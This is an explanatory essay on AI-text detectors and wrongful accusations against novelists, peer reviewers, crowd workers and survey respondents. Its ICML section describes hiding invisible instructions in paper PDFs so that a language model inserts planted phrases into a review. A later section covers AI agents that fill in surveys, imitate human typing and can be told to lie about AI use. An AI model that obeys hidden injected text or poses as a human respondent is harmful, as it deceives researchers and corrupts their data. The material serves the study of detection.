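Falade, a Nigerian doctoral student in chemistry in Dallas, wrote a debut crime novel, *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*. Minotaur, an imprint of Macmillan, won a fourteen-way auction for it with a two-book deal that various reports put at $2 million to $4 million. Falade's agents withdrew the manuscript at the end of July.

Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026) explains that an editor acquiring the book had raised questions. The agents went back to Falade, and they say that aspects of his story changed. They told publishers they could no longer "authenticate how the manuscript fully evolved from origin to completion", but didn't say that a machine had written it.

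Falade says that it didn't, and that he used AI only for research. He also says nobody asked him about AI, but the agents say they vetted the book with him before the auction. Outsiders can't tell which account is accurate. SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026), an unsigned blog essay, reports that he offered time-stamped drafts, notes and dated WhatsApp messages as evidence. Falade, who is Black, believes that people doubted him partly because of his race. One case can't show whether he is right, but racial prejudice can easily affect an informal decision made without a written procedure.

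Detectors had no official part in the decision. According to SmarterArticles, the agency ran none because it at first found Falade's explanation credible. Some trade publications say they scanned the book with Pangram, and Falade complains that a journalist put it through a detector without asking him. The resulting report listed 46 em dashes and 18 "not X, but Y" constructions. Such counts mean little without the length of the text. In an 80,000-word novel, 46 em dashes would be about one every 1,700 words, and many novelists use more.

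Plagiarism Today points out that the agents gave up a commission of at least $300,000, and presumably wouldn't have done so without serious reservations. But agents sell to the same few publishers for their whole careers, so they may also have feared damaging those relationships if the book was discredited after publication. Their decision is good evidence that they had lost confidence in Falade's account, but much weaker evidence about how he wrote the novel.

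### Wild Horse Country

O'Connor Mertens's debut, *Wild Horse Country*, is a love story set at a mustang sanctuary in Nevada. Her agent, Sara O'Keefe of Andrew Nurnberg Associates, wrote in a letter to colleagues, which Kathleen Schmidt reposted on Substack, that she had asked at the outset whether the author used AI and received a categorical no. The agency's contract forbids AI except for background research. O'Keefe had also run portions of the novel through checkers from Grammarly and Winston, and both classified those portions as human.

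In November, a British publisher told O'Keefe that Pangram had found signs of AI generation. According to Friedman's *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing* (2026), the publisher was reportedly Cornerstone, part of Penguin Random House UK. O'Connor Mertens showed O'Keefe eleven drafts and a notebook of character notes and plot plans. She said she had used Grammarly for punctuation, grammar and formatting, but had not used a language model to write her prose.

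O'Keefe dropped her anyway, "out of an abundance of caution", and began to undo deals already agreed. Her letter implies that this all took less than a day. The deals included a two-book sale in Germany, and offers in the Netherlands and Italy were also lost, according to *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026), a news item from Entangled Text, a company that sells AI writing software. O'Connor Mertens has publicly denied the allegation and is taking legal advice.

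O'Keefe wrote that she couldn't represent any work that was "AI generated or enhanced". That standard is strict, and "enhanced" might cover even the grammar tools O'Connor Mertens says she used. The letter doesn't give Pangram's score, so it isn't clear whether the software flagged a few pages or most of the book. The other two checkers' results don't necessarily contradict Pangram's, since O'Keefe gave them only portions of the novel and they may be worse at catching machine text.

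The author may have used a model and concealed it, grammar software may have reworded more than she realised, or Pangram may have made a mistake. Pangram's record on purely human prose makes a mistake less likely, though no audit has tested it on a large set of unpublished romance novels. The experiments on lightly polished text suggest that grammar software is a serious possibility. But ordinary punctuation fixes change far less than the polishing in those experiments, and nobody has said publicly which suggestions she accepted.

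### Who has to prove what

In the disputes over student essays, the ombudsman required the university to prove misconduct, but in publishing the authors had to show that they had written the books themselves. Plagiarism Today concludes that authors in 2026 are "fundamentally guilty until proven innocent".

A publisher isn't holding a trial, though, and its choice can be rational even when it thinks the author is probably honest. Suppose it expects a gain G from publishing a human-written book and a loss L if the book turns out to be machine-written. If p is the chance that a machine wrote it, dropping the book is the better bet when

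p > G / (G + L)

With an expected gain of $1 million and a possible loss of $5 million, the publisher would drop a book if the chance that a machine wrote it was above one in six. It would therefore drop a book that it thought 80% likely to be human-written. A misconduct panel that decides on the balance of probabilities would have to clear a student on the same evidence. The two differ because the publisher counts only its own losses, not those of an honest author.

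American copyright law makes L larger. It doesn't protect machine-generated text without enough human authorship, so a publisher might pay millions for a book that others could legally copy. Plagiarism Today calls this an extreme example, and a novel that a person wrote and a model polished would probably keep a good deal of protection. But a publisher is buying exclusive rights, and doubts about those rights lower their value.

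An author who loses a deal this way has few places to appeal. Orion Newby could ask a court whether Adelphi had followed its own disciplinary rules, but an author may have no comparable procedure to enforce. Friedman observes that many months after the first of these cases, no one seems to be suing the agents, publishers or detector companies. Lawsuits are slow and expensive, and the author would have to let the other side search private files. Ballard has spoken of legal action and Falade has hired a lawyer, so lawsuits may still come.

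The arrangement also discourages honesty. McIlroy warns authors that they could lose a contract by admitting to AI use for even a single sentence, and he expects them to hide it. Publishers will then trust authors' statements less and rely more on detectors, which can't distinguish an author who hid AI use from an honest one whose prose resembles a model's.

### What drafts and typing records can show

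Writers under suspicion usually offer process evidence, meaning records of how they produced the text.

| Evidence | What it can show | How someone who used a model could have it too |
|---|---|---|
| Outlines and character notes | The author planned the story | A model can write prose from the author's plan |
| Successive drafts | The text developed over time | A model can help with every revision |
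| Edit history | When each passage entered the document, and how much at once | The author can retype a model's text instead of pasting it |
| Keystroke log | Typing speed, pauses and deletions | The author can retype the text and make changes on the way |
| A draft reliably dated before ChatGPT | Much of the prose is older than the tool | A model may have revised it later |

Friedman argues that drafts and notes prove very little about who wrote the final text. A writer stuck on a book can give a chatbot all the notes and earlier versions, then ask it over many conversations to repair a plot hole, improve the ending or fix the pacing. Good notes make the chatbot more useful for this. The writer will then have many genuine drafts, even though the final text is largely the model's. Some people, particularly those without a paid chatbot, may instead picture a writer who types one prompt, receives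 a novel and so has no drafts.

An edit history would show if someone pasted in a whole chapter at once, and a keystroke log would also record the rhythm of the typing. Text copied from another screen tends to be typed in order and at a steady pace, while people who are composing stop, go back and delete. Someone who knows this can imitate it. Retyping a 90,000-word novel at 40 words a minute takes under 38 hours, which is little work for a deal worth $2 million. The check may work better in schools, because a student who uses a chatbot to avoid an evening's work saves less time if they must still type out the essay with convincing pauses.

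Plagiarism Today advises authors to write in software that saves a document's history, keep all their notes and back everything up. Friedman thinks such efforts won't matter in the end. Both can be right. Suppose 90% of novelists who write unaided can produce several drafts, as can 60% of those who let a model write much of the prose. Having drafts is then only 1.5 times as common among the unaided writers, so it does little to clear anyone. Having none is four times as common among those who used a model, so an unaided writer whose hard drive fails could look guilty.

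Friedman goes too far, however, if "little to nothing" means that drafts can't help at all. An agent with eleven drafts could run the same detector on each one and see when the flagged passages first appeared. If the detector rated the prose human until the author ran a late draft through grammar software, that would support the author's account. If whole flagged chapters appeared from one draft to the next, the agent could ask how the author wrote them. O'Keefe's letter doesn't mention such a comparison, which would take longer than a day.

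#### Thélyson Orélien's files

Thélyson Orélien, a Haitian-Canadian writer, won a French prize, the Prix du Roman Fnac, for the novel *C'était ça ou mourir*. Entangled Text's *Prize-winning French novelist dropped from Goncourt list* (2026) reports that a pseudonymous X account then posted Pangram results labeling the book 100% AI-generated, and that the Prix Goncourt, France's best-known literary award, dropped it from the longlist. Orélien also faced separate plagiarism claims. He denied using AI and said he had drafted the novel in 2019. A reliably dated draft from that year would be strong evidence, because ChatGPT came out three years later.

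The Quebec author had stopped compiling evidence by mid-October, according to Entangled Text's *Quebec author drops effort to prove novel was not written* (2026). His Canadian publisher, Boréal, then cut ties with him. Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author* (2026) reports that an outside analysis had found traces of AI-related markers in the metadata of some files, the hidden information that software saves with a document. Boréal said it couldn't establish exactly how AI was used and that there might never be a definitive answer. A marker may show that an AI tool handled a file, but not whether the tool wrote a chapter or corrected its spelling.

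### Certifying human authorship

The Authors Guild has warned that an author can lose a contract because of a false positive. In January 2025, it began offering a "Human Authored" certification. An author registers a book, declares that a person wrote the text, and signs a licence to display the Guild's mark. The rules allow minor uses of AI, such as checking spelling and grammar.

The mark depends on the author's word. It creates a public record and gives the Guild legal grounds to act against misuse, which should deter some people from lying. But O'Keefe already had her client's spoken assurance and a contract that banned AI, and neither outweighed the scan. A certificate based on the same assurance probably wouldn't have either. If O'Connor Mertens's account is accurate, a book like hers could qualify for the mark and still be flagged by a detector.

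McIlroy expects a different kind of certificate to take over eventually. Instead of vouching for originality, authors would take responsibility for the words as their own, whatever tools they had used. Readers who care about how a text was written would learn nothing from this, but authors would no longer have to prove something that drafts, logs and declarations can't establish.

### Scans by agents and publishers

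Publishers have reason to worry about AI-written novels. A Stony Brook University study found that about 20% of more than 14,000 self-published novels on Amazon were "substantially" AI-written, according to FutureParty's *Shy Girl Novel Is Pulled From Publishing*. Dibia describes what appears to be the same study, with a sample of about the same size. Books with a lot of detected AI text displaced books with none from high sales ranks, and no book disclosed AI use. Authors who write their own novels therefore lose sales when machine text goes unnoticed. These figures depend on a detector, so they can't show that detectors are accurate.

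Some authors are open about using AI. The romance writer Coral Hart says she earned $1 million this year (Whitehead, 2026, *South African Author Says She Has Published 370 AI-Assisted Novels*). One of her books reached Amazon's top 100, though most are for niche audiences.

Editors who don't use detection software have to rely on their own reading, which may not help much. SmarterArticles describes an experiment in which 119 people compared pairs of 100-word passages, one from a detective novel by Agatha Christie or Dorothy L. Sayers and the other rewritten by GPT-4.1. They told the two apart in 297 of 595 cases, or 49.9%, while a simple statistical model using single words was right 98% of the time. SmarterArticles takes this as proof that editors can't tell the difference, but it doesn't identify the participants as editors. They also had only 90 seconds per pair, whereas an editor reads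 the whole book. Still, *Shy Girl* went through copy-editing at Hachette, and the public complaints came from readers.

Friedman considers current detectors very reliable on long texts. She also likes that Pangram marks individual passages, because an editor can see that one chapter looks human and another doesn't, and ask the author about the difference. She suggests opening with "I can tell AI has been involved in some way", but this assumes the author used AI, and an author who didn't has no AI use to explain. McIlroy would open with "Let's discuss this", and only after several detectors had agreed, which allows for the software being wrong.

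It isn't clear how many agents scan manuscripts for AI text. Friedman says that the agents and publishers who do mostly use Pangram, and that Penguin Random House has said openly that it uses AI detection. In *Are Agents Running Your Work Through Pangram?*, the agent Kate McKean (2026) answers, "We have so many better things to do."

### Scans by readers

In the summer of 2026, the newsletter platform Substack built Pangram, an AI-text detector, into its site so that any user could scan a post and see a percentage. CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026) traces the deal to Jasmine Sun, a journalist and former Substack product manager, who repeatedly urged the company to work with Pangram. Chris Best, who runs Substack, argued that readers lose trust in authorship when they have to wonder whether what they are reading is real, and that this also threatens writers who use AI thoughtfully.

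404 Media's *Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a ‘Witch Hunt’* reports two kinds of objection to the tool. Some people who write without AI fear being falsely flagged. Alice Lemee, a ghostwriter, said that one false accusation could damage a reputation almost irreversibly. A more accurate detector would ease that fear, but Mack Collier, who openly uses AI, objects to the stigma even when the scan is right, because he thinks the help makes his posts better.

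Sam Illingworth, a professor who writes about AI, objects that a scan starts from suspicion and leaves no room for conversation. He also worries that scans will wrongly flag non-native speakers and neurodivergent writers. He likes another feature that Substack introduced at the same time, a "How I make this" statement in which writers explain their process.

Substack's safeguards partly address this. Writers can switch off detection before or after publishing a post, and can report and remove scans they believe are mistaken. The company says scores don't affect how easily readers find a newsletter. But a writer who posts machine text can remove a scan as easily as one Pangram has wrongly flagged, so the feature works best on writers who don't mind being checked. Substack also can't stop a reader from copying a post into Pangram's own site and publishing the result, as happened to Orélien.

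People who publish AI-detection scans are mostly looking for a positive result. Semafor's *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram* (2026) reports that Pangram has received credit for exposing AI use at the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. These exposures can't show how often the tool is wrong, because hardly anyone announces that a novel passed a scan. The writer Derek Thompson, who thinks AI slop is worth cleaning up, told readers he fears "AI-writing witch hunts".

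### "AI-generated" as a bad review

Many accusations of machine writing don't involve software, including those in the 863 critical Amazon reviews that Dibia studied. Such accusations appeared in 4.4% of these reviews, and in 35.1% of those for books about generative AI. The share among all reviews is presumably much lower, because Dibia took the reviews that other customers had found most helpful and deliberately included extra one-star reviews.

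Dibia could sort 36 of the accusations by their main evidence. Seven gave no evidence, eight pointed to prose style, and seven said the book was shallow or generic. Another seven cited more concrete evidence, with four pointing to visible AI output and three doubting that the author existed. Reviewers who alleged AI also complained much more than other critics about thin content and poor presentation, which fits the idea that reviewers often use "AI-generated" just to mean "bad".

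Two of the accusations are certainly wrong. In 2024 a reviewer wrote that most of a book published in 2018 was AI-generated, and in 2025 another complained that a book published in 2019 read as if copied from ChatGPT. The publication dates settle both cases without drafts or detectors, unlike the disputes over the novels.

Books in formulaic genres are also accused of being machine-written. All six accusations against computer-security books were about guides to the CompTIA exams, which are structured around the published exam objectives. Four of the six were about the same guide, whose reviewers may have recognised machine text or may have disliked a kind of writing that was predictable long before chatbots.

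The accusations didn't visibly harm sales among the books Dibia sampled, but these were all bestsellers, so the sample would have missed any book whose sales an accusation had ruined. Books with at least one accusation had a median bestseller rank of 5.5, compared with 7 for the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The most accused title, *The ChatGPT Millionaire*, had an average rating of 4.1 stars.

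## Peer reviewers and paid raters suspected of using AI

In November 2025, Graham Neubig, an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, suspected that a chatbot had written some of the peer reviews he received from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. According to *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI* (2025), the reviews were "very verbose with lots of bullet points" and asked for analyses that reviewers in the field don't normally want. Neubig couldn't prove his suspicion from this, so he offered a reward on X to anyone who would scan all the conference's papers and reviews for AI-written text. Pangram's chief executive answered the next day.

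### Reviews at ICLR

ICLR publishes its reviews, so Pangram could download all 75,800 of them. The company used a version of its detector that sorts text into five levels: fully human, lightly AI-edited, moderately AI-edited, heavily AI-edited and fully AI-generated (Emi, 2025, *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*). The detector classified 15,899 reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. ICLR let reviewers use a model for spelling and grammar if they disclosed it, so many of the reviewers flagged for AI involvement may have broken no rule.

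To check for false positives, Pangram ran the same software on ICLR's reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT. It labelled none of them fully generated and about one in 10,000 heavily edited, which suggests that there were at least 10,000 reviews. By the 3/n rule, it then probably mislabels fewer than 0.03% of human reviews as fully generated, or about 23 out of 75,800, which is too few to explain the 21%. But the 2022 reviews contained no AI editing, so they couldn't test whether the software can tell a heavily edited review from a generated one. If a reviewer read the paper, noted some objections in halting English and had a chatbot write them up, the review could get either label.

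Reviews with more AI text gave higher scores, and Emi argues from this that reviewers left their judgement as well as their wording to AI. That is plausible, but reviewers who use chatbots may already be more lenient.

Within days, ICLR announced that it would use detectors to pick out suspect papers and reviews, but wouldn't treat their results as proof. It would reject a paper only if a senior organiser found concrete evidence, such as a false claim or a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. Reviewers who posted very poor reviews could have their own papers rejected.

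The ICLR organisers ran two AI detectors on every review and told area chairs, the researchers who oversee a group of papers, which reviews both detectors had classed as entirely machine-written (ICLR, 2026). They asked the area chairs to treat this as one sign of low quality, like an unusually short review. Their retrospective on the conference doesn't give the number of flagged reviews.

This protects a careful reviewer who writes like a chatbot, as long as the area chair can see that the review is good. But the area chairs learned of the flag before they judged the quality. The Chinese teachers who saw a high AI score before marking an essay gave it almost 13 fewer marks, and area chairs may be influenced in the same way.

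Invented references were easier to confirm than AI-written reviews, because people can look up whether a reference exists but not whether a reviewer wrote a sentence. ICLR's software for finding invented references made many mistakes, such as flagging foreign papers whose titles the authors had translated, but at least three people then checked each flagged paper.

### ICML's hidden phrases

ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, used no style detectors on its reviews. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), who helped run the conference, explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that reviewers could choose between two policies. Policy A banned language models, while Policy B allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. Nobody who strongly preferred Policy B had to work under Policy A, and everyone under Policy A had explicitly agreed to it.

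The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases. For each paper they picked two at random and hid an instruction in the PDF, invisible to human readers, that told any language model to include both phrases in its review. A reviewer who gave the file to a chatbot and pasted in the answer would submit the two phrases without noticing. Someone then read every flagged review, in case the reviewer had found the instruction and was only mentioning it.

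The method caught 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, about 1% of all reviews. The organisers deleted those reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used a model for more than half of theirs. They also rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers had broken the ban. One version of the post by Agarwal and colleagues attributes these rejections to 398 reviewers, and another to 506, which is the number of all reviewers caught. The rejections also penalised co-authors, who may have had nothing to do with the reviews.

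A planted phrase is better evidence than style because the organisers chose it at random. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, who developed the method, could therefore control its error rate without assuming anything about how people write. Suppose an honest review happens to contain 20 of the 170,000 phrases. The chance that both of the phrases drawn for that paper are among them is

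(20 × 19) / (170,000 × 169,999) ≈ 1 in 76 million

Across about 80,000 reviews, the chance that even one contains the wrong two listed phrases by accident is about one in 1,000. Sounding like a chatbot adds almost nothing to the risk, since even a review with 100 of the listed phrases would have only a one in 3 million chance of containing the wrong two.

Finding both phrases shows that a model processed the PDF and that some of its output reached the review. It doesn't show whether the reviewer read the paper, and Agarwal and colleagues say they make no judgement about the reviewers' intentions or the quality of their reviews. Whether the reviewer read the paper didn't matter under a total ban, but the phrases would have been much weaker evidence of misconduct under Policy B, which let reviewers ask a chatbot to explain the paper.

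The method also misses a lot. In tests, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but not always. Reviewers could also remove the instruction or work around it, and the trick was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. So 1% is a minimum for ICML, and it isn't comparable with Pangram's 21%, which comes from a conference that allowed some AI use.

NeurIPS, a third large conference, also hid prompts in papers in 2026. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences' use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, Atito, who found a prompt in her own paper, calls hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" and says people put too much blame on reviewers. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, calls them "viable and feasible". NeurIPS used Pangram on submissions to one of its tracks, and 273 of 969 papers scored 100%. The organisers warn that a score of 100%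 means substantive AI use in many parts of a paper, and that a person may still have written some of it.

### Crowd workers and survey respondents

AI companies also depend on the judgement of people they never meet. Workers on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) label images, compare chatbots' answers and fill in questionnaires for small sums. Developers use this work to train and evaluate models. If workers give their tasks to a chatbot, one model trains or grades another while the developer believes that people did the work.

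In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West asked MTurk workers to summarise research abstracts, a task well suited to chatbots. Using keystrokes and a text classifier, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers used a language model. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), put the share at around 30%. Asking workers not to use models and making it harder to do so, for example by blocking copy and paste, cut the share by about half. The AI-assisted summaries were good but resembled one another.

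That sameness can harm honest workers. *Algorithms of Suspicion* (Irani, 2026) describes how engineers give several workers the same item and treat the majority's answer as correct. If two of three workers consult the same chatbot, the third, who answered unaided, may look like the one making mistakes.

By 2025, suspected AI use varied widely by platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones with 50 people on Prolific, a platform geared towards academic research, and 49 on MTurk. They suspected people of using AI if they copied the questions and pasted in outside text, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted to using AI. Under these criteria, they suspected 8% of people on Prolific and 84% on MTurk.

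Xu and Malkin could not confirm these suspicions, but they could compare them with raters' judgments. Across four versions of the survey, two raters suspected six people whose logs had raised no suspicion. If the log-based classifications were correct, the raters misjudged about 4% of the human respondents. When the survey asked for the shape of a red ball, 80% of the suspected AI users answered "sphere" or "spherical", while 69% of the others said it was round or a circle. But up to 31% of the others could have said "sphere" too, so a researcher who discarded every "sphere" might exclude many honest respondents.

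### AI agents in surveys

Most of these suspects were probably people using a chatbot, but an AI agent can fill in a whole survey by itself. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built one to show this was possible. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the agent imitates mouse movements, hesitations and typing errors.

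Researchers disagree about how many AI agents are taking real surveys. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* checked 5,200 respondents and flagged 11% to 16% of those on MTurk, but 1% or fewer on every other platform. Even the flagged answers looked more like they came from old-fashioned scripts than from language models. But in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, 6% to 41% of respondents failed tests for AI, depending on the platform.

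False positives could explain part of the difference. In the second study, 2.4% of people tested in person also failed. If honest people online fail at the same rate and every agent fails, humans would account for almost two in five failures on the platform where 6% failed, and about one in 28 on the platform where 41% failed. The human share could be higher, because people at home are probably more distracted than people with a researcher in the room.

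The low estimate comes from a study that Prolific funded, using Prolific's own detection tool. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the tool made no mistakes on 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. With 124 human surveys, its false-positive rate could be as high as 2.4%, and Westwood objects that outsiders can't test the tool. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) complain that Westwood hasn't released his code, and add that completing one survey is much easier than keeping up an account on a platform that tracks devices and behaviour over time. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

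Reading survey answers is little help in telling whether an AI agent completed the survey. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026), detectors recognised fully generated answers but did little better than chance when an agent had completed the survey. Combining four behavioural cues across all of a respondent's answers raised the average AUROC from 0.61 to 0.75, which is still too low to justify excluding anyone.

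### People mistaken for bots

Researchers were already mistaking survey-takers for machines before ChatGPT. In 2022, Webb and Tangney reported that less than 3% of the responses in their MTurk sample came from humans. Leib Litman, co-founder of the survey company CloudResearch, investigated MTurk accounts with a history of bad data. His team showed them pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, and 96% gave the Indian names, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant. The team then invited suspected bots to video interviews and met people from other countries, many with little English, who took surveys for the money. A researcher studying Americans still had good reason to leave them out. According to Irani, such workers did better than Americans on tasks that suited their cultural knowledge.

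A detector could repeat this mistake with the people who rate AI systems. If 200 of a panel's 1,000 raters use AI, and a detector flags 90% of the AI users and 5% of the honest raters, a company that removes everyone flagged will remove 180 AI users and 40 honest raters. Some detectors flag second-language writers more often than other writers, so 32 of those 40 might come from a group of 100 who write in their second language.

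| Raters | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| AI users | 200 (20%) | 20 (3%) |
| Honest, second language | 100 (10%) | 68 (9%) |
| Honest, first language | 700 (70%) | 692 (89%) |

The filter has removed a third of the second-language raters but only about 1% of the other honest raters. The panel now underrepresents second-language users, although its average opinion may have become more accurate. Suppose that 60% of the second-language raters, 30% of the other honest raters and 10% of the AI users choose the plainer of two answers. The true figure among all the honest raters is 34%, compared with 29% on the full panel and 32% on the filtered one. The filter therefore helps a company that only wants the average, but it hurts one that wants to know what second-language users need, because it leaves fewer of them to ask and removes the ones whose English sounds most like a chatbot's.

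### Evidence of wrongful exclusion

There seems to be no documented case of a rating platform removing someone because a detector flagged answers as AI that later proved to be the person's own. The closest is an anonymous Glassdoor complaint about Outlier, which hires people to train chatbots. In *Deactivated without warning after being invited to a better project*, a contractor reports losing the account over four alleged violations, including "AI-generated content", and blames Outlier's own AI suggestion tool, which the company had described as an essential part of the work. Nobody has verified this. If it is true, the text did contain AI output, but Outlier unfairly punished the contractor for following instructions.

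Germain's *Writers Are Being Fired Anyway* reports that Kimberly Gasuras, an Ohio reporter who says she doesn't use AI, lost work on the freelance platform WritersAccess after its check with Originality.ai, an AI detector, flagged her writing. She wrote blog posts for companies and was not a paid rater.

There is better evidence that raters have gone unpaid, but not that platforms gave AI use as the reason. Business Insider's *Some contractors who worked on OpenAI projects say Handshake AI is withholding thousands of dollars in pay* describes five raters whose accounts Handshake suspended. Handshake cited discrepancies in their credentials, slow work and work done outside the United States. It told one contractor that there was "no appeal process" (Business Insider, 2026). In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, an Outlier worker in India reports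 receiving no pay for about three days of comparing chatbots' answers. Outlier had suspended the worker's account over an unspecified breach of policy.

Irani documents a clearly mistaken suspension, although it didn't involve AI text. MTurk suspended a mother and son who worked from the same house, because their shared internet address made them look like one person with two accounts. After worker organisers intervened, Amazon reinstated the mother and gave her a $10 gift card for two weeks of lost earnings.

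The lack of documented false positives is weak evidence that platforms aren't making them. A rater who gets no reason, no appeal and no copy of the detector's result can't show that the result was wrong. Irani also points out that a California law on fair treatment by online marketplaces lets the marketplaces withhold information if disclosing it might hinder fraud prevention.

### Checks that ignore style

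Platforms and researchers can look for AI use without judging anyone's prose, but these checks can also catch honest people.

| Check | What it can show | Who might fail it wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Asking about AI use | Whether a person or agent admits it | Careless respondents |
| Paste and keystroke logs | Whether text came from outside the survey | People who draft or translate elsewhere |
| Hidden instructions | Whether a model read the page | People using dark mode or screen readers |
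| A number visible only in motion | Whether a person is looking at the screen | People with poor eyesight |
| Identity document and live video | Whether a person opened the account | People without suitable documents |

Asking people not to use AI takes almost no effort. When Xu and Malkin did so on Prolific, suspected use fell from 8% to zero, though with 50 people in each group, the drop could be chance. The request also deterred some commercial agents. In February 2026, Claude's agent completed 17 of 30 ordinary surveys but refused all 30 that asked for human answers. Gemini's agent refused every survey. In 61 of the 63 surveys that agents completed, they reported AI use when a question asked about it, though someone who builds an agent to cheat can tell it to lie.

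Blocking copy and paste worked badly on MTurk. When Xu and Malkin blocked it in their survey there, 29% of the responses were useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question, and some people seem to have disabled the tracking software.

Logs of how people enter their answers are more promising. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* flagged people who pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of their answers, then compared the keystrokes with each answer by hand. Prolific sells an automated check of people's behaviour, and its page *What is an authenticity check?* says that 98.7% of the check's flags are right and that it wrongly flags 0.6% of genuine responses. Both figures can hold only if at least 31% of the responses in the company's test involved AI. If 8% of responses involved AI, as in Xu and Malkin's survey, and the check still wrongly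 flagged 0.6% of genuine ones, at most 94% of its flags would be right.

According to Prolific's *What are authenticity checks?*, a flagged participant first gets a warning. Repeated flags can lead to a temporary ban that support staff can't lift. Participants can dispute a rejected submission, however, and a person reviews the case before Prolific puts an account on hold over these flags.

Ignoring style doesn't fully protect second-language writers. A rater who writes in her own language and pastes in a translation leaves much the same trace as one who pastes in a chatbot's opinion. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a survey of about 800 Prolific participants in which the most common reason for using AI was needing help expressing one's thoughts.

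Hidden instructions are riskier in surveys than in ICML's papers. Prolific's *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study?* advises against them because dark mode or a screen reader can reveal the text to a person, who may obey it. A survey-taker told to include the word "banana" might do so, but a scientist would probably hesitate to put two odd phrases in a review.

Other checks test whether a person is there. *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025) uses a number that people can pick out from its motion. Of 182 people, 99.5% read it correctly, and none of the models tested could, though newer ones might. Prolific asks new participants for an identity document and a live video selfie. Either check may keep out an agent working alone, but a person can pass both and then ask a chatbot for answers.

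Xu and Malkin paid everyone who took part, including the people they suspected. Paying the 41 suspects in the ordinary MTurk survey cost about $51. Paying suspects rewards some cheats and doesn't restore an honest person's answers to the data, but it lets researchers discard a doubtful response without withholding someone's wages because of a guess.

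## Genuine messages and documents dismissed as machine-made

Officials and journalists learn about much wrongdoing from complaints, comments on proposed rules, witness statements and leaked documents. A regulator who wrongly discards a resident's complaint may lose the only account of what happened, whereas a researcher who wrongly discards one honest survey answer still has hundreds of others. Anyone accused in such a text has a reason to call it fake, and chatbots have made that claim easier to believe.

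### Calling a true report fake

The liar's dividend is the benefit a politician gains by calling a true report fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) reports five survey experiments that measured it among 15,287 American adults. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made offensive remarks. In two of the experiments, some people watched a video of the remarks and others read a transcript. Participants then saw either no reply from the politician or a claim that the story was misinformation. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and the other blamed political opponents. The researchers wrote these replies themselves and told participants so afterwards.

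The table shows how much each reply raised support for the politician, in standard deviations, compared with no reply.

| Reply | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is hard to know what is true | 0.19 | 0.24 | no clear gain | no clear gain |
| My opponents are behind this | 0.15 | 0.21 | no clear gain | 0.14 |

In the 2021 experiment, 44% of people who read about a politician's scandal and saw no reply said they wouldn't support the politician. Among people who saw the politician falsely call the story misinformation, 32% to 34% said the same. The false claims even won over some supporters of the other party.

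Schiff and colleagues suggest that false claims worked less well against video because people think video is harder to fake. The wording may also have mattered. Politicians in the text version denied that the story was true, while those in the video version alleged that the footage was a deepfake, which somebody would have had to go to the trouble of making. In 2021 the gap between text and video was only just statistically significant. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) point out that the first explanation assumes people readily believe what they see. Video generators have improved so much since 2022 that they may no longer do so.

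The experiments are limited evidence about chatbots because nobody in them alleged that a machine had written anything, and the last one ran in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. A plain denial may also work about as well as a claim of misinformation. In one experiment that compared both with an apology, only the claim of misinformation did significantly better than the apology, but the difference between the claim and the denial could easily have been due to chance.

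The effect on what people believed is also uncertain. In the experiment with the clearest question, 44% of those who saw no reply thought the politician had made the remarks, compared with about 35% of those who saw a claim of misinformation. Three experiments with a vaguer question found no clear change. In a further experiment, Schiff and colleagues found that a fact-check can eliminate the politician's gain, but this helps only when somebody can check the facts.

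### Comments to California's air regulators

A false claim that a message is fake is easier to believe when people know that fake messages exist. The best-known recent example comes from the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in Orange County and much of the Los Angeles area. In June 2025 its board considered fees starting at $100 on new gas furnaces and $50 on new gas water heaters. The district estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths.

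More than 20,000 emails opposing the rules arrived through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for advocacy campaigns. The board usually receives only a handful of comments on an agenda item. It rejected the rules 7 to 5, and agency insiders told the *Los Angeles Times* that the emails had almost certainly influenced the decision. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of that newspaper's report, gives other possible reasons for the vote. A federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any penalties on gas appliances in court, and many of the roughly 250 people who joined the meeting were worried about costs.

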